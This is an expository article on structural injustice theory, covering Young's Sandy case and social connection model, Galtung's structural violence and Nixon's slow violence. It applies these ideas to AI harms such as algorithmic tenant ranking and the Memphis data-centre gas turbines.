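# Structural injustice theory and its application to AI harms

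## What structural injustice means

Structural injustice is a systematic threat of domination or deprivation that some groups face because of their position in society. Many people produce it together while acting mostly within accepted rules. Domination means living under a power that can interfere in one's choices without having to answer for it. Deprivation means lacking what one needs to live a decent life. The best-known version of this idea in political philosophy comes from Iris Marion Young (1949–2006), a political theorist at the University of Chicago. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up because they keep finding cases in which people end up badly off and either no one seems to be at fault or too many people could be.

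There is no agreed theory of structural injustice. In *What Is Structural Injustice?*, a collection by political theorists, philosophers and lawyers, Browne and McKeown (2024) begin by admitting that the term has many rival interpretations and causes a good deal of confusion. But much of the discussion starts from one story, which is also the easiest introduction to the idea.

### The case of Sandy

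Young's (2003) lecture at the University of Kansas, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, imagined Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer has bought her apartment building in the central city and plans to turn it into condominiums, so she has to leave. At first she doesn't much mind, because the building is falling apart, the rent seems too high, and she spends more than three hours a day on buses.

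Sandy looks for a home closer to work, but most homes around the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments are very expensive. The suburban apartments she could afford are mostly on the far side of the city. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her. She applies for a housing subsidy and learns that the wait is about two years. Since every affordable place means a long journey, she spends her savings on a down payment on a car. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom apartment forty-five minutes' drive from the mall, where the children will have the bedroom and she will sleep on a fold-out bed. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there typically do. Having spent her savings on the car, she can't pay it and now faces homelessness.

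Young rejected bad luck as an explanation for Sandy's situation because a city with a healthy capitalist economy and no large-scale non-profit housing will predictably have too few decent, cheap homes year after year. She admitted in a footnote that she had no space to defend the distinction between bad luck and social causes. The distinction needs a defence because "luck egalitarians" such as Ronald Dworkin and Gerald Cohen hold that society also owes people something for undeserved bad luck. On their view, Sandy could be merely unlucky and still have a claim.

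Individual wrongdoing does not fully explain Sandy's situation. Young gives Sandy a steady job and has her spend most of her free time with her children, so that she is not to blame. The landlord who sold the building could have kept it or found her another home, but neither law nor custom requires landlords to do so. Somebody did let the old building decay, and Young held in the same lecture that landlords who neglect their buildings deserve blame and punishment, but better maintenance would not have lowered the rents near the mall.

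Young judged the arrangement unjust. Renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, brokers, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners all go about their ordinary business, and their combined actions produce the shortage. She granted that some people would contest her judgment, but assumed it was correct for the rest of the lecture. The case of Sandy therefore illustrates the claim that such injustices exist but does not prove it.

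Young may not have fully ruled out wrongdoing in Sandy's story. Virginia Mantouvalou, a labour lawyer, pointed out in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), that the story contains hardly any law. Some property rule let the owner evict a mother of two, and the welfare rules failed to protect her. Mantouvalou compares Sandy with Toni, a care worker who gets her jobs through an agency, with irregular hours and no pay for travel between clients. Toni claims benefits while she looks for something better, and learns that she will lose them unless she applies for agency work again. No employer breaks the law here, but a legislature, which is an identifiable agent, wrote the benefit rules. McKeown counts homelessness among the injustices that powerful agents could remedy but do not.

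### Structure, position and group

A social structure consists of the rules, norms, resources and material conditions that together determine which positions people occupy and what options each position gives them. Sandy faces all four. Property law allows the sale, and custom sets the deposit. Her savings can cover a car or a deposit, but not both. Planners chose the routes of the highways and rail lines long ago, and tenants cannot change them.

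A social position is a place in such a structure, for example tenant, landlord or data worker, with typical constraints and opportunities for whoever fills it. Another low-paid tenant with two children would have nearly the same options as Sandy. The owner of several apartment complexes and the head of a zoning board have far more freedom to act, although Young noted that they face constraints too.

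Young held that structures exist only in what people do, and warned against picturing them as a scaffold that stands whether or not anyone is on it. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because her job is there and partly because people around her regard suburbs as more comfortable than city centres. People who act on that belief help to bring better schools and shops to the suburbs and draw people and money away from some city neighbourhoods, which eventually makes the belief true. Sandy also adds, very slightly, to the demand for suburban housing that prices her out.

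In this theory, a group is a set of people who share a social position, whether or not they know one another or feel that they belong together. Claims about structure are claims about groups; Young thought that hundreds of thousands of Americans could tell a version of Sandy's story. Such claims can be made alongside charges against individuals. Jonathan Wolff, in his chapter for Browne and McKeown, quotes an example from *Black Power* (1967) by Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton. White terrorists in Birmingham, Alabama, bombed a black church and killed children, and most of society deplored it. In the same city, five hundred black babies died each year because they lacked proper food, shelter and medical care. Convicting the bombers would not have prevented these deaths. Ture and Hamilton called the bombing individual racism and the infant deaths institutional racism.

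### Harm and wrong

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harms from wrongs. In his account, a harm is a setback to an interest, meaning anything in which a person has a stake, that leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wrong is morally indefensible treatment of one person by another, and it gives the person wronged a complaint of justice. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, argue that most writing on the harms of AI ignores this distinction.

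Harms and wrongs often occur separately. A man who attacks a stranger and gets hurt when the stranger fights back has been harmed but not wronged. An employee who loses her job in a justified layoff may suffer a great deal without having grounds for complaint, even if an automated system picked her name. An earthquake cannot wrong the people it harms, but a builder who put up shoddy houses can. Diberardino and colleagues think the difference matters in practice because a wrong usually gives somebody a stronger duty to act than a harm does. Writers who call everything a harm may understate what companies and regulators owe.

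Wolff argues that social structures can cause harm without injustice. When millions of shoppers switch to buying online, hundreds or thousands of existing businesses lose trade, but it is far from clear that those still making a decent profit have grounds for complaint. Similarly, drivers who each choose a sensible route can end up in gridlock. Wolff therefore sets four conditions for structural injustice: a social structure, a process that keeps it in place, significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and a reason to regard that harm as unjust.

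That last requirement is the hardest. Wolff suggests several ways a harm might meet it, and doesn't claim that his list is complete. The harm may fall on people who are already disadvantaged, which fits Sandy's case well. It may upset plans that people had good grounds to make, as when a family moves to an area for its bus service and the service stops. Or other people may gain from the loss, though Wolff doubts that every structural injustice needs a winner. A sense of grievance doesn't settle whether the requirement is met. Wolff cites the sociologist Arlie Hochschild, who found working-class white supporters of Donald Trump convinced that others were getting unfair access to social resources ahead of them. He observes that people readily attribute their own misfortunes to structure and everyone else's to personal choices.

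In Feinberg's account, a wrong involves one person treating another unjustly, but if Sandy has a complaint, it is not obvious whom she should address it to. Jude Browne, in her chapter for Browne and McKeown, describes Young's idea as a sort of "wrong without wrongdoing", and much of the later dispute is over whether there can be such a thing.

### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" adds to the trouble because it has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story that the encyclopedia article *Responsibility* retells. A ship's captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. The first "responsible" refers to the captain's job, the second to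 what he caused, and the third to his state of mind.

Four senses of responsibility matter for structural injustice. *Causal* responsibility means only that a person's conduct contributed to an outcome. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a visitor who knocks over and breaks a valuable vase in someone's hall. If he stumbled because a child ran into him, he is causally responsible for the damage but not to blame for it.

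*Blame-based* responsibility also requires, on the usual analysis that Duff sets out, that the visitor had control over what happened and that he knew about the vase or could fairly be expected to have known. Carelessness is enough for blame. A person is culpable for an outcome when others may rightly blame her for it because of what she did, intended or negligently failed to do.

*Legal* responsibility depends on the law, and it can be narrower or wider than blame. Under the English statute that Duff discusses, the visitor commits criminal damage only if he breaks the vase intentionally or recklessly, so a merely careless visitor deserves blame but is not guilty of the crime. Other offences are "strict". For example, someone who causes polluting matter to enter protected waters is guilty even if he could not reasonably have known that he was doing so. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust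 because they condemn people who are not at fault.

*Forward-looking* responsibility means having a task. The captain had the task of keeping his passengers safe before anything went wrong. People can acquire such a task without having done anything wrong.

The four senses of responsibility give different results in Sandy's case. The young professionals who want to live downtown give investors a reason to finance conversions like the one that forced Sandy out of her home. They therefore have some causal responsibility for the shortage, although nobody can trace the sale of one building to one couple's purchase. They have broken no law, and Young did not think them culpable. Young based her theory on the forward-looking sense, and held that everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it.

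### The terms needed for AI

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. A landlord who turns away every applicant without three months' rent in hand is following a very simple one. The other definitions here follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI risks. In machine learning, developers run a program over many examples, the training data, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it picks up patterns in the examples, rather than writing out the rule in full. The result is a model, and a model together with its other parts, such as a chat window, makes up an AI system. Deployment means putting the system into real-world use. A large language model is a model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise.

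Suppose a letting agency ranks applicants with such a system, and Sandy is placed near the bottom. Six parties contributed to her rejection: the data suppliers, the company that trained the model, the second company that built a product on it, the agency that bought the product, the clerk who followed the ranking, and the regulator who permitted it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The more contributors there are, the harder it is to find one who did enough, and knew enough, to deserve the blame.

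A harm is not a structural injustice merely because many people contributed to it. If a bridge collapses because a dozen contractors were careless, each may deserve part of the blame. Structural injustice also differs from what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls systemic risk, which arises when AI changes how people behave or how organisations and societies work. That category covers harms whether or not they are unjust.

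A theory of structural injustice has to explain how a structure can harm people when it exists only in what people do and most of them mean no harm. It also has to explain why Sandy's situation is unjust when a shopkeeper's loss of trade may not be. And if tenants, landlords, planners and voters all share the task of changing the structure, the theory has to explain how large each one's share is and what would count as having done it.

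## Structural violence and slow violence, from 1969

More than thirty years before Young told the story of Sandy, the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung (1930–2024) wrote about harm that has no culprit. Galtung helped found peace research, the academic study of war and its prevention, but he thought the field's goal was too modest. If peace is the absence of violence, and violence means only deliberate physical attacks, then a country whose poor die decades earlier than its rich can still be at peace. To avoid that conclusion, *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) proposed a much wider definition of violence.

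### Violence without an attacker

Galtung defines violence as whatever causes the gap between people's actual physical and mental condition and what it could be, or stops that gap from closing. What it could be depends on the knowledge and resources of the time. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable and so not violence, but one today is violence because the means to prevent it exist. Galtung accepted the odd consequence that progress can increase the amount of violence in the world. If a new medicine reaches only some people, the gap widens for the rest, even though nobody's health has become worse.

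The definition requires some agreement about what a life could be, and people agree less easily about mental life than about physical life. Galtung counted avoidable illiteracy as violence because almost everyone values reading, but he didn't count a society having fewer Christians than it could, because the value of being Christian is controversial. He conceded that consensus was an unsatisfactory test but did not pursue the problem further.

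Galtung called violence *personal* when someone commits it and *structural* when there is no such actor. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, he wrote, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural. The example is awkward because the million husbands are actors too. He calls the harm structural because it comes from the combined actions of many people and would continue if others took their places. A feudal order harms those at the bottom whoever the lords are, and whether or not the lords understand what they are doing. Structural violence is based on unequal power, above all the power to decide who gets which resources. People with low incomes also tend to have little schooling, poor health and little influence, so they find it hard to organise against the arrangement.

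Galtung also called structural violence "social injustice", but he was less interested in guilt than in consequences. He warned that an ethics directed against intended harm would miss most structural harm. He thought people overlook structural violence because its victims may come to believe that nothing is wrong, whereas the victim of a beating usually knows about it and may complain. In a society that hardly changes, he wrote, structural violence can seem "as natural as the air around us".

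### Counting the lost years

If inequality kills, we should be able to compare its toll with that of war. Galtung and Høivik (1971), in *Structural and Direct Violence*, proposed measuring both in years of life lost rather than in deaths, because they felt that a child's death is a greater loss than an adult's. Suppose a society has the medicine, money and organisation to give its members an average life expectancy of *c* years. Let *L*(*S*) be the life expectancy of people at social position *S*, which runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. People at that position then lose *c* − *L*(*S*) years each, on average. Galtung and Høivik stressed that *c* describes a potential world, not an ideal one. Most countries could raise average health by redistributing the resources they already have.

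Choosing the baseline, *c*, is harder than doing the subtraction. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts life expectancy in 2023 at about 54.5 years in Nigeria, 73.2 in the world and 84.7 in Japan. Nigerians therefore lose 18.7 years on average when compared with the world and 30.2 when compared with Japan. Neither baseline is quite what the method requires. The deprivation being measured already lowers the world average, and Nigeria could hardly reach Japan's level by redistributing its own wealth. A baseline built on Nigeria's present resources would probably give a smaller loss than the comparison with Japan. The choice also affects whose conduct is in question. A national baseline limits the question to richer and poorer Nigerians, while a global one includes everyone who holds a share of the world's wealth.

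In 1976, Gernot Köhler and Norman Alcock chose a global baseline, the life expectancy people would have if every country had the world's average income. They estimated it by comparing countries' life expectancy with their national income per person. The Context Institute later repeated the exercise with figures for 1979 and got a baseline of 70 years. India then had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52. Dividing the population by life expectancy gives 13 million deaths a year. Dividing it by 70 instead gives 9.7 million, so about 3.3 million deaths were "extra". With a baseline of 76 years, which Japan, Iceland and Sweden had reached, the figure would have been 4.1 million. Worldwide, the method gave 14 million extra deaths in 1965 and 11 million in 1979, and China accounted for three quarters of the fall.

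These totals are very rough. Dividing population by life expectancy gives the right number of deaths only if the population's size and age mix are stable, and a young, growing country has fewer deaths than this calculation gives. The link between income and life expectancy also doesn't prove that redistributing income would add the missing years of life. Later researchers have mostly measured something narrower. Hillesund and Østby (2026), in *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, know of no attempt by conflict researchers to quantify structural violence as such, and instead review studies of inequality in income, land, education and political influence.

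### Farmer's patients

The idea did better in medicine, largely thanks to Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who worked for many years in Haiti. In *Structural Violence and Clinical Medicine*, Farmer, Nizeye and colleagues (2006) call social arrangements structural because they belong to the political and economic organisation of society, and violent because they injure people. They point out that HIV attacks the immune system in only one way, but how soon a patient dies depends on food, other infections and whether anyone offers treatment.

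Their account of infant feeding in rural Rwanda shows how a sensible rule can do this kind of harm. Health authorities promoted breastfeeding for all babies, because formula made with dirty water causes deadly diarrhoea. That was good advice before HIV, which mothers can pass on through their milk. Farmer's team gave infected pregnant women antiretroviral drugs, and supplied formula, bottles, stoves and kerosene for boiling water. In Haiti, the same approach had cut transmission from as much as 25 to 40 percent to as little as 2 percent. Policy experts objected that stigma would keep Rwandan women away, but every pregnant woman the team found to be infected wanted the drugs and asked for help with the formula. The Rwandan project was only a year old, and the team was reporting on its own work. Still, they had found a way to reduce the harm without first ending poverty. Farmer and colleagues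 thought a great many people would die while others waited for economic development to wipe out tuberculosis.

Other health researchers have found the term "structural violence" harder to apply. *As Natural as the Air Around Us* (2018) reviews its use in health research and finds that it explains a lot but is too vague to measure easily. The review also notes one advantage over the usual phrase, "social determinants of health", which sounds more passive.

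### Slow violence

Rob Nixon, a literary scholar, thought Galtung's account was too static. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), he described harm that builds up out of sight, over years and across large areas, so people don't usually regard it as violence. His examples include oil pollution in the Niger Delta, the defoliants that American forces sprayed on Vietnam, and the decades of illness after the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India.

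Nixon attributes the neglect to how slowly the harm happens. News coverage favours explosions and falling buildings, and slow poisoning offers no single day on which to report it. A politician who pays to prevent it will probably have left office before anyone notices the benefit. Most of the victims are poor and have little access to reporters or officials. Courts usually require a particular act and a particular injury, and the link between them becomes harder to prove with each year of delay. A cancer may appear twenty years after the exposure, when the patient has breathed in many other substances and the company has changed hands.

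Nixon's account therefore covers cases that don't fit Galtung's distinction well. Slow violence can have an identifiable perpetrator, as at Bhopal, and still go unpunished because the injuries appear late. Structural violence can also kill quickly, as when a patient without insurance dies after a hospital turns her away.

### Too broad a word?

The economist Kenneth Boulding, one of Galtung's friendlier critics, agreed that poverty deserved far more attention but thought "structural violence" was a misleading metaphor. According to Hillesund and Østby, he argued in 1977 that the phrase suggests poverty works like a thug beating someone up, when very different processes create and sustain it. Treating poverty and violence as one thing could divert attention from the structures that do lead to violence. Less friendly critics complained that the term seemed to cover everything Galtung disliked.

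The philosopher C. A. J. Coady (1998) developed the complaint in *Violence*. He argued that people use the word to mean beatings and torture, not unfair taxes or discriminatory housing policies, though such policies may lead to violence or require it for their enforcement. Using one word for all of these encourages the comfortable belief that all social evils are the same problem, with one solution. Better gun laws might reduce shootings in the United States without affecting poverty. Coady also objected that Galtung's followers assume violence is always wrong, and so avoid the question of when it is justified. He thought a police marksman in Melbourne was right to use violence in 1994, when he shot a gunman who had killed two strangers and was still firing.

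Mark Vorobej replied in *Structural Violence* (2008) that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of Coady's criticisms. The 1969 article supports Vorobej on two points. Galtung held that personal and structural violence can each exist without the other and that people should act against both, which suggests he did not expect a single cure. He also classed lying as violence while allowing that a lie may sometimes be the least evil option, so he did not treat all violence as forbidden. Coady's point about ordinary speech is harder to answer, since few people would call an unfair tax violence. In TRANSCEND Media Service's *Structural Violence Re-Explored*, Galtung later agreed with a critic that his approach was very general, and called it a framework for thought that needs to be applied to specific conflicts.

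Another worry is that talk of structures hides the people who run them. Farmer's best-known case concerns Haitian villagers who lost their fertile land to a dam, moved to poor soil and fell ill. Wolff retells it in his chapter for Browne and McKeown, and finds it hard to see what the word "violence" adds beyond rhetorical effect, since the concept looks virtually identical to structural injustice. American University's *Tracing Paul Farmer's Influence* notes that powerful actors in Washington planned and funded the dam, and that Farmer made this part of his explanation. A structural account can therefore name agents, although Galtung's definition doesn't require anyone to look for them. Galtung did suggest finding them by watching who defends a structure when it is under threat, but he added that those with the most to lose may send others to defend it.

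### Algorithmic and bureaucratic violence

Writers on technology have kept the word "violence" despite these objections. Mimi Onuoha, an artist and researcher, used "algorithmic violence" in 2018 for the harm an automated system does by preventing people from meeting their basic needs. This is close to Galtung's definition, with software as part of the structure. The geographer Sara Safransky applied the term in 2020 to a tool that sorts city neighbourhoods by the strength of their housing markets. Officials in Detroit and elsewhere used the results to decide where to invest, and Safransky argued that such sorting can repeat the effects of past racial discrimination in lending.

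Office procedures could do similar damage long before anyone automated them. In *Red Tape* (2012), the anthropologist Akhil Gupta described officials in northern India who handed out pensions and other aid to the poor. Many of them wanted to help, but the procedures produced arbitrary results, for instance when an official had to guess the age of an applicant who had no birth certificate. Gupta called the resulting deaths structural violence. Coady's objection has some force here, because a refused pension is not an assault. But the word "violence" does give researchers a reason to find out whether the applicant went without food or medicine, which a study that counts only wrong decisions would miss.

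### Gas turbines in Memphis

AI can also harm bodies more directly, through the mining for its hardware and the power plants that supply it. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data centre called Colossus in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. It is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that formerly enslaved people founded. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

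In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, released aerial images showing 35 turbines at the site. xAI had applied for an air permit for 15 but did not yet have one. Local officials had held that portable turbines needed no permit if they stayed for less than a year. In June the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act, and xAI replied that the turbines complied with all applicable laws. The Shelby County Health Department granted the permit for 15 turbines in July. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the exemption for portable units in new turbine rules.

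The measurements do not establish how much harm the turbines did. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the Law Center objected that they left out ozone. Researchers at the University of Tennessee analyzed satellite data for *Time* magazine and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen 79 percent since before xAI arrived. Both findings could be correct, since peak levels can rise steeply while a test on another day finds nothing alarming. Neither finding shows that any particular resident fell ill because of xAI.

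Much of this is an ordinary dispute about fault, specifically whether the company needed permits. Galtung's test, whether the harm would continue if other people took over, separates that dispute from the rest of the case. A different owner might have waited for the grid, so the turbines depended on a choice. But Boxtown already had an oil refinery, a steel mill and a gas-fired power station nearby, and another buyer of the site might well have added to the pollution. Nixon's point about time also applies, because the local exemption depended on whether a machine stayed for a year, while the illnesses that residents fear can take decades to develop.

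Both writers leave questions about duties unanswered. Galtung wrote that action should address structural as well as personal violence, but his definition gives no way to decide who should act. The county can refuse permits, and xAI can install better pollution controls. It is much less clear what to ask of the people who use Grok, the chatbot that Colossus helps train, or of Memphis residents who live upwind and benefit from xAI's taxes.

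## Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice, 1990 to 2011

Young's early work was about what makes a society unjust. She later took up the question of who should end a harm that no one in particular is to blame for, and she worked out her answer only in the last few years of her life.

### Justice beyond distribution

Young began *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) by criticizing other political philosophers, who usually thought a society was just if it shared out income, goods and opportunities fairly. She agreed that shares matter, but thought this approach takes for granted the institutions that produce them, including the rules about who makes decisions, who does which jobs and whose culture counts as normal. She argued that adding power to the list of things to share out doesn't help, because power is a relation between people, not something they hold.

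Young therefore named two main forms of injustice, domination and oppression, and neither is simply a bad distribution. Oppressed people can't fully develop and use their abilities or express their needs, thoughts and feelings. As Young explains in *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), a reprint of the book's best-known chapter, many Americans associated the word "oppression" with tyrants and would readily have applied it to South Africa under apartheid, but not to their own country. Young adopted the wider sense used by the left-wing movements of the 1960s, which also covers disadvantages that come from the everyday practices of a well-meaning liberal society. People who keep such oppression going are "usually simply doing their jobs or living their lives", so new rulers or a few new laws won't end it.

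Young thought that for every oppressed group, some other group is privileged in relation to it, but she did not think that this other group must be its oppressor. Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) takes her to mean that another group always benefits. That is a slightly stronger claim, since one group can be better off than another without gaining from the other's misfortune.

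In 1990 Young's idea of a group was also narrower than it later became. She distinguished groups from classifications, such as everyone who drives the same make of car, and from clubs, which people join. Members of a social group share a way of life or a history, and usually find themselves in the group rather than choosing it. For example, some Jews in Vichy France had no Jewish identity until others marked them out. By this standard, Sandy and the other tenants who can't afford the suburbs are barely a group, but when Young wrote about Sandy in 2003, she treated a shared position as enough to make people a group.

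### The five faces

Young doubted that any one definition could fit the oppression of women, Black Americans, old people and industrial workers alike, so she described five conditions.

*Exploitation* is a steady transfer of the results of one group's work to another group. Young took the idea from Karl Marx, who wanted to explain how owners could live off workers who were legally free to leave. She extended it to women's unpaid work at home, which frees men for more rewarding activities, and, more tentatively, to the menial jobs that Americans expect Black and Latino workers to fill. Redistribution alone can't end exploitation because the transfer resumes if the working arrangements stay the same.

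*Marginalisation* happens to people whom the labour market cannot or will not use. Young thought it was perhaps the most dangerous of the five, because people with no recognised part in social life may face destitution or even extermination. Welfare payments can relieve their poverty, but officials then tend to act as if claimants had given up their privacy and their right to judge what is good for them. Marginalisation can also harm people who are not poor, such as old people who have a comfortable income but feel useless.

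*Powerlessness* is the condition of people who take orders and hardly ever give them. Young had in mind the difference between professionals and everyone else. Professionals may have a boss, but they usually have some discretion over their daily work, opportunities to advance, and a manner that makes strangers listen.

*Cultural imperialism* means that a dominant group treats its own experience as everyone's, and so overlooks and stereotypes other people. *Violence* covers physical attacks and harassment, a much narrower category than in Galtung's work. It counts as oppression when all members of a group know they are liable to attack because they belong to it.

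Any one of these conditions is enough to make a group oppressed. Young thought that white workers with jobs suffer exploitation and powerlessness but not marginalisation, whereas gay men suffer cultural imperialism and violence but are not exploited as gay men. She wanted to end what she considered fruitless disputes over whose oppression was most fundamental.

### Sweatshops

In the mid-1990s, campaigners began handing out leaflets at shops such as Gap and Disney, telling customers about the factories that made the clothes. During the 1999–2000 academic year, students on hundreds of American campuses held rallies, occupied buildings and went on hunger strike to make their universities take responsibility for the workers who made college sportswear. Many people found the demand absurd because they had not caused the conditions in those factories and didn't control anyone who had.

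Young thought this reply was correct on the usual understanding of responsibility, and concluded that the campaigners must have a different understanding in mind. She set out this different understanding in *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (Young, 2004) and then in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005), a conference paper whose longer version has the same title (Young, 2006).

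The typical worker in Young's account is a young woman, sometimes only 13 or 14, who works ten to sixteen hours a day in peak season in a hot building with blocked exits. If she tries to organise a union, she risks being dismissed, beaten or killed. A long chain of companies separates her from the customer. In Young's example, the department store chain J.C. Penney bought clothes from an American importer, which passed the order to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Most companies in the chain have no legal responsibility for the ones below them, and writers on AI later recognised this arrangement in their own field. The workers' wages often come to less than 6 percent of the shop price, or under $1.20 on a $20 shirt.

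Young still had to explain why a shopper in Chicago should owe anything to a seamstress in Manila as a matter of justice. John Rawls and David Miller held that people have duties of justice only to members of their own political community. Peter Singer held that nationality is irrelevant and that everyone should reduce suffering wherever it occurs. Young disagreed with Rawls and Miller because borders are largely accidents of history, and with Singer because a common humanity doesn't explain why this shopper has a responsibility to this seamstress in particular. She borrowed the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people have obligations to those whose conduct they rely on. Someone looking for a cheap sweatshirt relies on a manager somewhere to keep costs down, perhaps by not installing smoke detectors. This connection exists even if the shopper doesn't know about the smoke detectors.

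### The definition, clause by clause

According to the 2005 paper, structural injustice exists when many actions combine within institutions to put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities. At the same time, the arrangement lets others dominate or gives them plentiful resources. Young distinguishes this from an individual's wrongdoing and from a state's deliberate repression. Structural injustice results from many people and organisations pursuing their own aims within accepted rules.

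Young's requirement of combined action excludes an earthquake, but not the housing market that put poor families in the weakest buildings. "Large categories of people" excludes one tenant's quarrel with one landlord. "Systematic" excludes a run of bad luck, because the danger has to come with a person's social position. The word "threat" broadens the definition, because a seamstress with a kind employer is still under threat if she would have no protection from a cruel one.

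Young defines structural injustice in terms of "domination or deprivation", so ordinary constraint doesn't qualify. She points out that all social structures both constrain and enable people, so a complaint of injustice has to show how the constraints affect people's opportunities. Inequality alone isn't enough either, if nobody is dominated or lacks the means to develop their abilities.

The clause about other people's advantages excludes shared hardship, such as a drought that ruins every farmer in a region. Wolff doubts this clause. In later versions, Young changed other people's advantage from plentiful resources to a wide range of opportunities, which fits better with her objection to thinking only about distribution.

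Young's exclusion of deliberate repression makes structural injustice narrower than oppression had been in 1990. Apartheid was oppression, but it does not count as structural injustice because a government imposed it on purpose. The clause about accepted rules is harder to reconcile with Young's main example, because factory owners who pay less than the legal minimum wage are breaking the rules. She answers by distinguishing the owners' offences from the legal ordering, pricing and shopping that reward owners for committing them. Young writes in the 2011 book that people act within the accepted rules "for the most part", which allows for both.

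### The liability model and its limits

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, whoever caused a harm is at fault if they had the control and knowledge that blame requires. Young includes strict liability because it also assigns responsibility for a past harm to a particular party. The usual purpose is punishment or compensation, and finding one party guilty tends to clear the others.

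Young wanted to keep this model. She blamed sweatshops first on factory owners, and then on governments that fail to enforce their own labour laws. But both have partly valid excuses. An owner close to bankruptcy can say that importers will go elsewhere if he raises his prices. The government of a poor country can say that it needs the jobs, competes with other poor countries for them, and can't afford enough inspectors. These excuses don't cover beatings or sixteen-hour shifts. Still, punishing one owner leaves the incentives unchanged, and Young expected two new factories to open for each one that closed.

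Young's main objection to relying on liability alone is that individual contributions to structural injustice cannot be traced. Nobody can trace one worker's lost wages to the purchase of one sweatshirt, because too many other decisions come in between. Jude Browne, in her chapter for the volume she edited with McKeown, suggests that this untraceability could be considered a defining feature of structural injustice.

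Young also thought that blame is a poor way to get people to act together, because people who feel accused look for excuses or for someone else to accuse. In a case like this they easily find both, since others really are involved. The campaign that inspired this psychological claim provides mixed evidence for it. The brands at first denied responsibility. Pressure from campaigners eventually moved them to act, though some observers called the changes cosmetic.

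Young turned for an alternative to Hannah Arendt, who had thought about what ordinary Germans owed for the crimes of the Nazis. Arendt distrusted the claim that all Germans were guilty, because if everyone is guilty, nobody in particular is. In her view, individuals are guilty only of what they did themselves, but as members of a community they also bear *political* responsibility for what others do in its name. They can escape that responsibility only by leaving the community, and then they take on the responsibilities of the one they join.

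Young kept Arendt's distinction between guilt and political responsibility but rejected her reason for it. Young argued that political responsibility comes from the ways people affect one another through work, trade and housing, not from membership of a political community, as Arendt held. People set up political institutions to regulate these connections, so the connections come first, and responsibility extends across borders when they do. Young also found it misleading to talk of responsibility for things we have not done, because shoppers, for example, do act when they buy goods, even though nobody can isolate the effect.

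Young made a related criticism of Thomas Pogge, who argued that rich countries impose an unjust economic order on the poor. She accepted that some officials, for example at the International Monetary Fund, might deserve blame for particular decisions. But she objected that saying "we" imposed the whole system on "them" returns to a claim about liability, and excuses too many ordinary people in both rich and poor countries.

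Young died in August 2006, before finishing *Responsibility for Justice*, her book on structural injustice. It was published in 2011. Her husband writes in the preface that the text is as she left it in 2005, apart from minor editing, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The book begins with American welfare policy. The writers Charles Murray and Lawrence Mead had argued that poor people should take more responsibility for their own lives, and in 1996 Congress put "personal responsibility" into the title of its welfare reform. Young objected that people who talk this way assume that background conditions are fair and that everyone who isn't poor already behaves responsibly.

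### The social connection model

Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. She distinguished the model from liability in five ways.

Young's social connection model does not single out culprits and absolve everyone else. A court can convict the thugs who beat up a union organiser, and the manager who hired them, without settling what the brand and its customers should do.

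Young's social connection model also questions normal conditions. When a court orders compensation, it tries to put the victim back where she would have been if nothing unusual had happened. This does not help a worker whose usual situation is the problem. Young's examples of such conditions include the fashion seasons, companies putting advertising ahead of wages in their budgets, and the unemployment that brings several applicants for every terrible job.

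The model is mainly forward-looking. An oil spill is over by the time anyone sues the tanker's owner, but sweatshops will go on producing harm unless somebody intervenes. People still have to study the past to understand how the process works, but they don't need to divide up the blame for it before they intervene.

The responsibility is shared, in a sense Young took from the philosopher Larry May. Each person is personally responsible, although nobody can measure each person's share of the outcome. A corporation, by contrast, can be responsible for something even if none of its employees is personally responsible for it.

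Finally, people can discharge this responsibility only through collective action. A shopper who stops buying a brand alone changes nothing in the factory, and probably buys something else made in similar conditions, but an organised boycott might work. Young called the responsibility political for this reason. By politics she meant any public effort to persuade others and organise with them, whether or not it goes through the state. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, builds on this to argue that people should take part in global civil society instead of leaving justice to state institutions.

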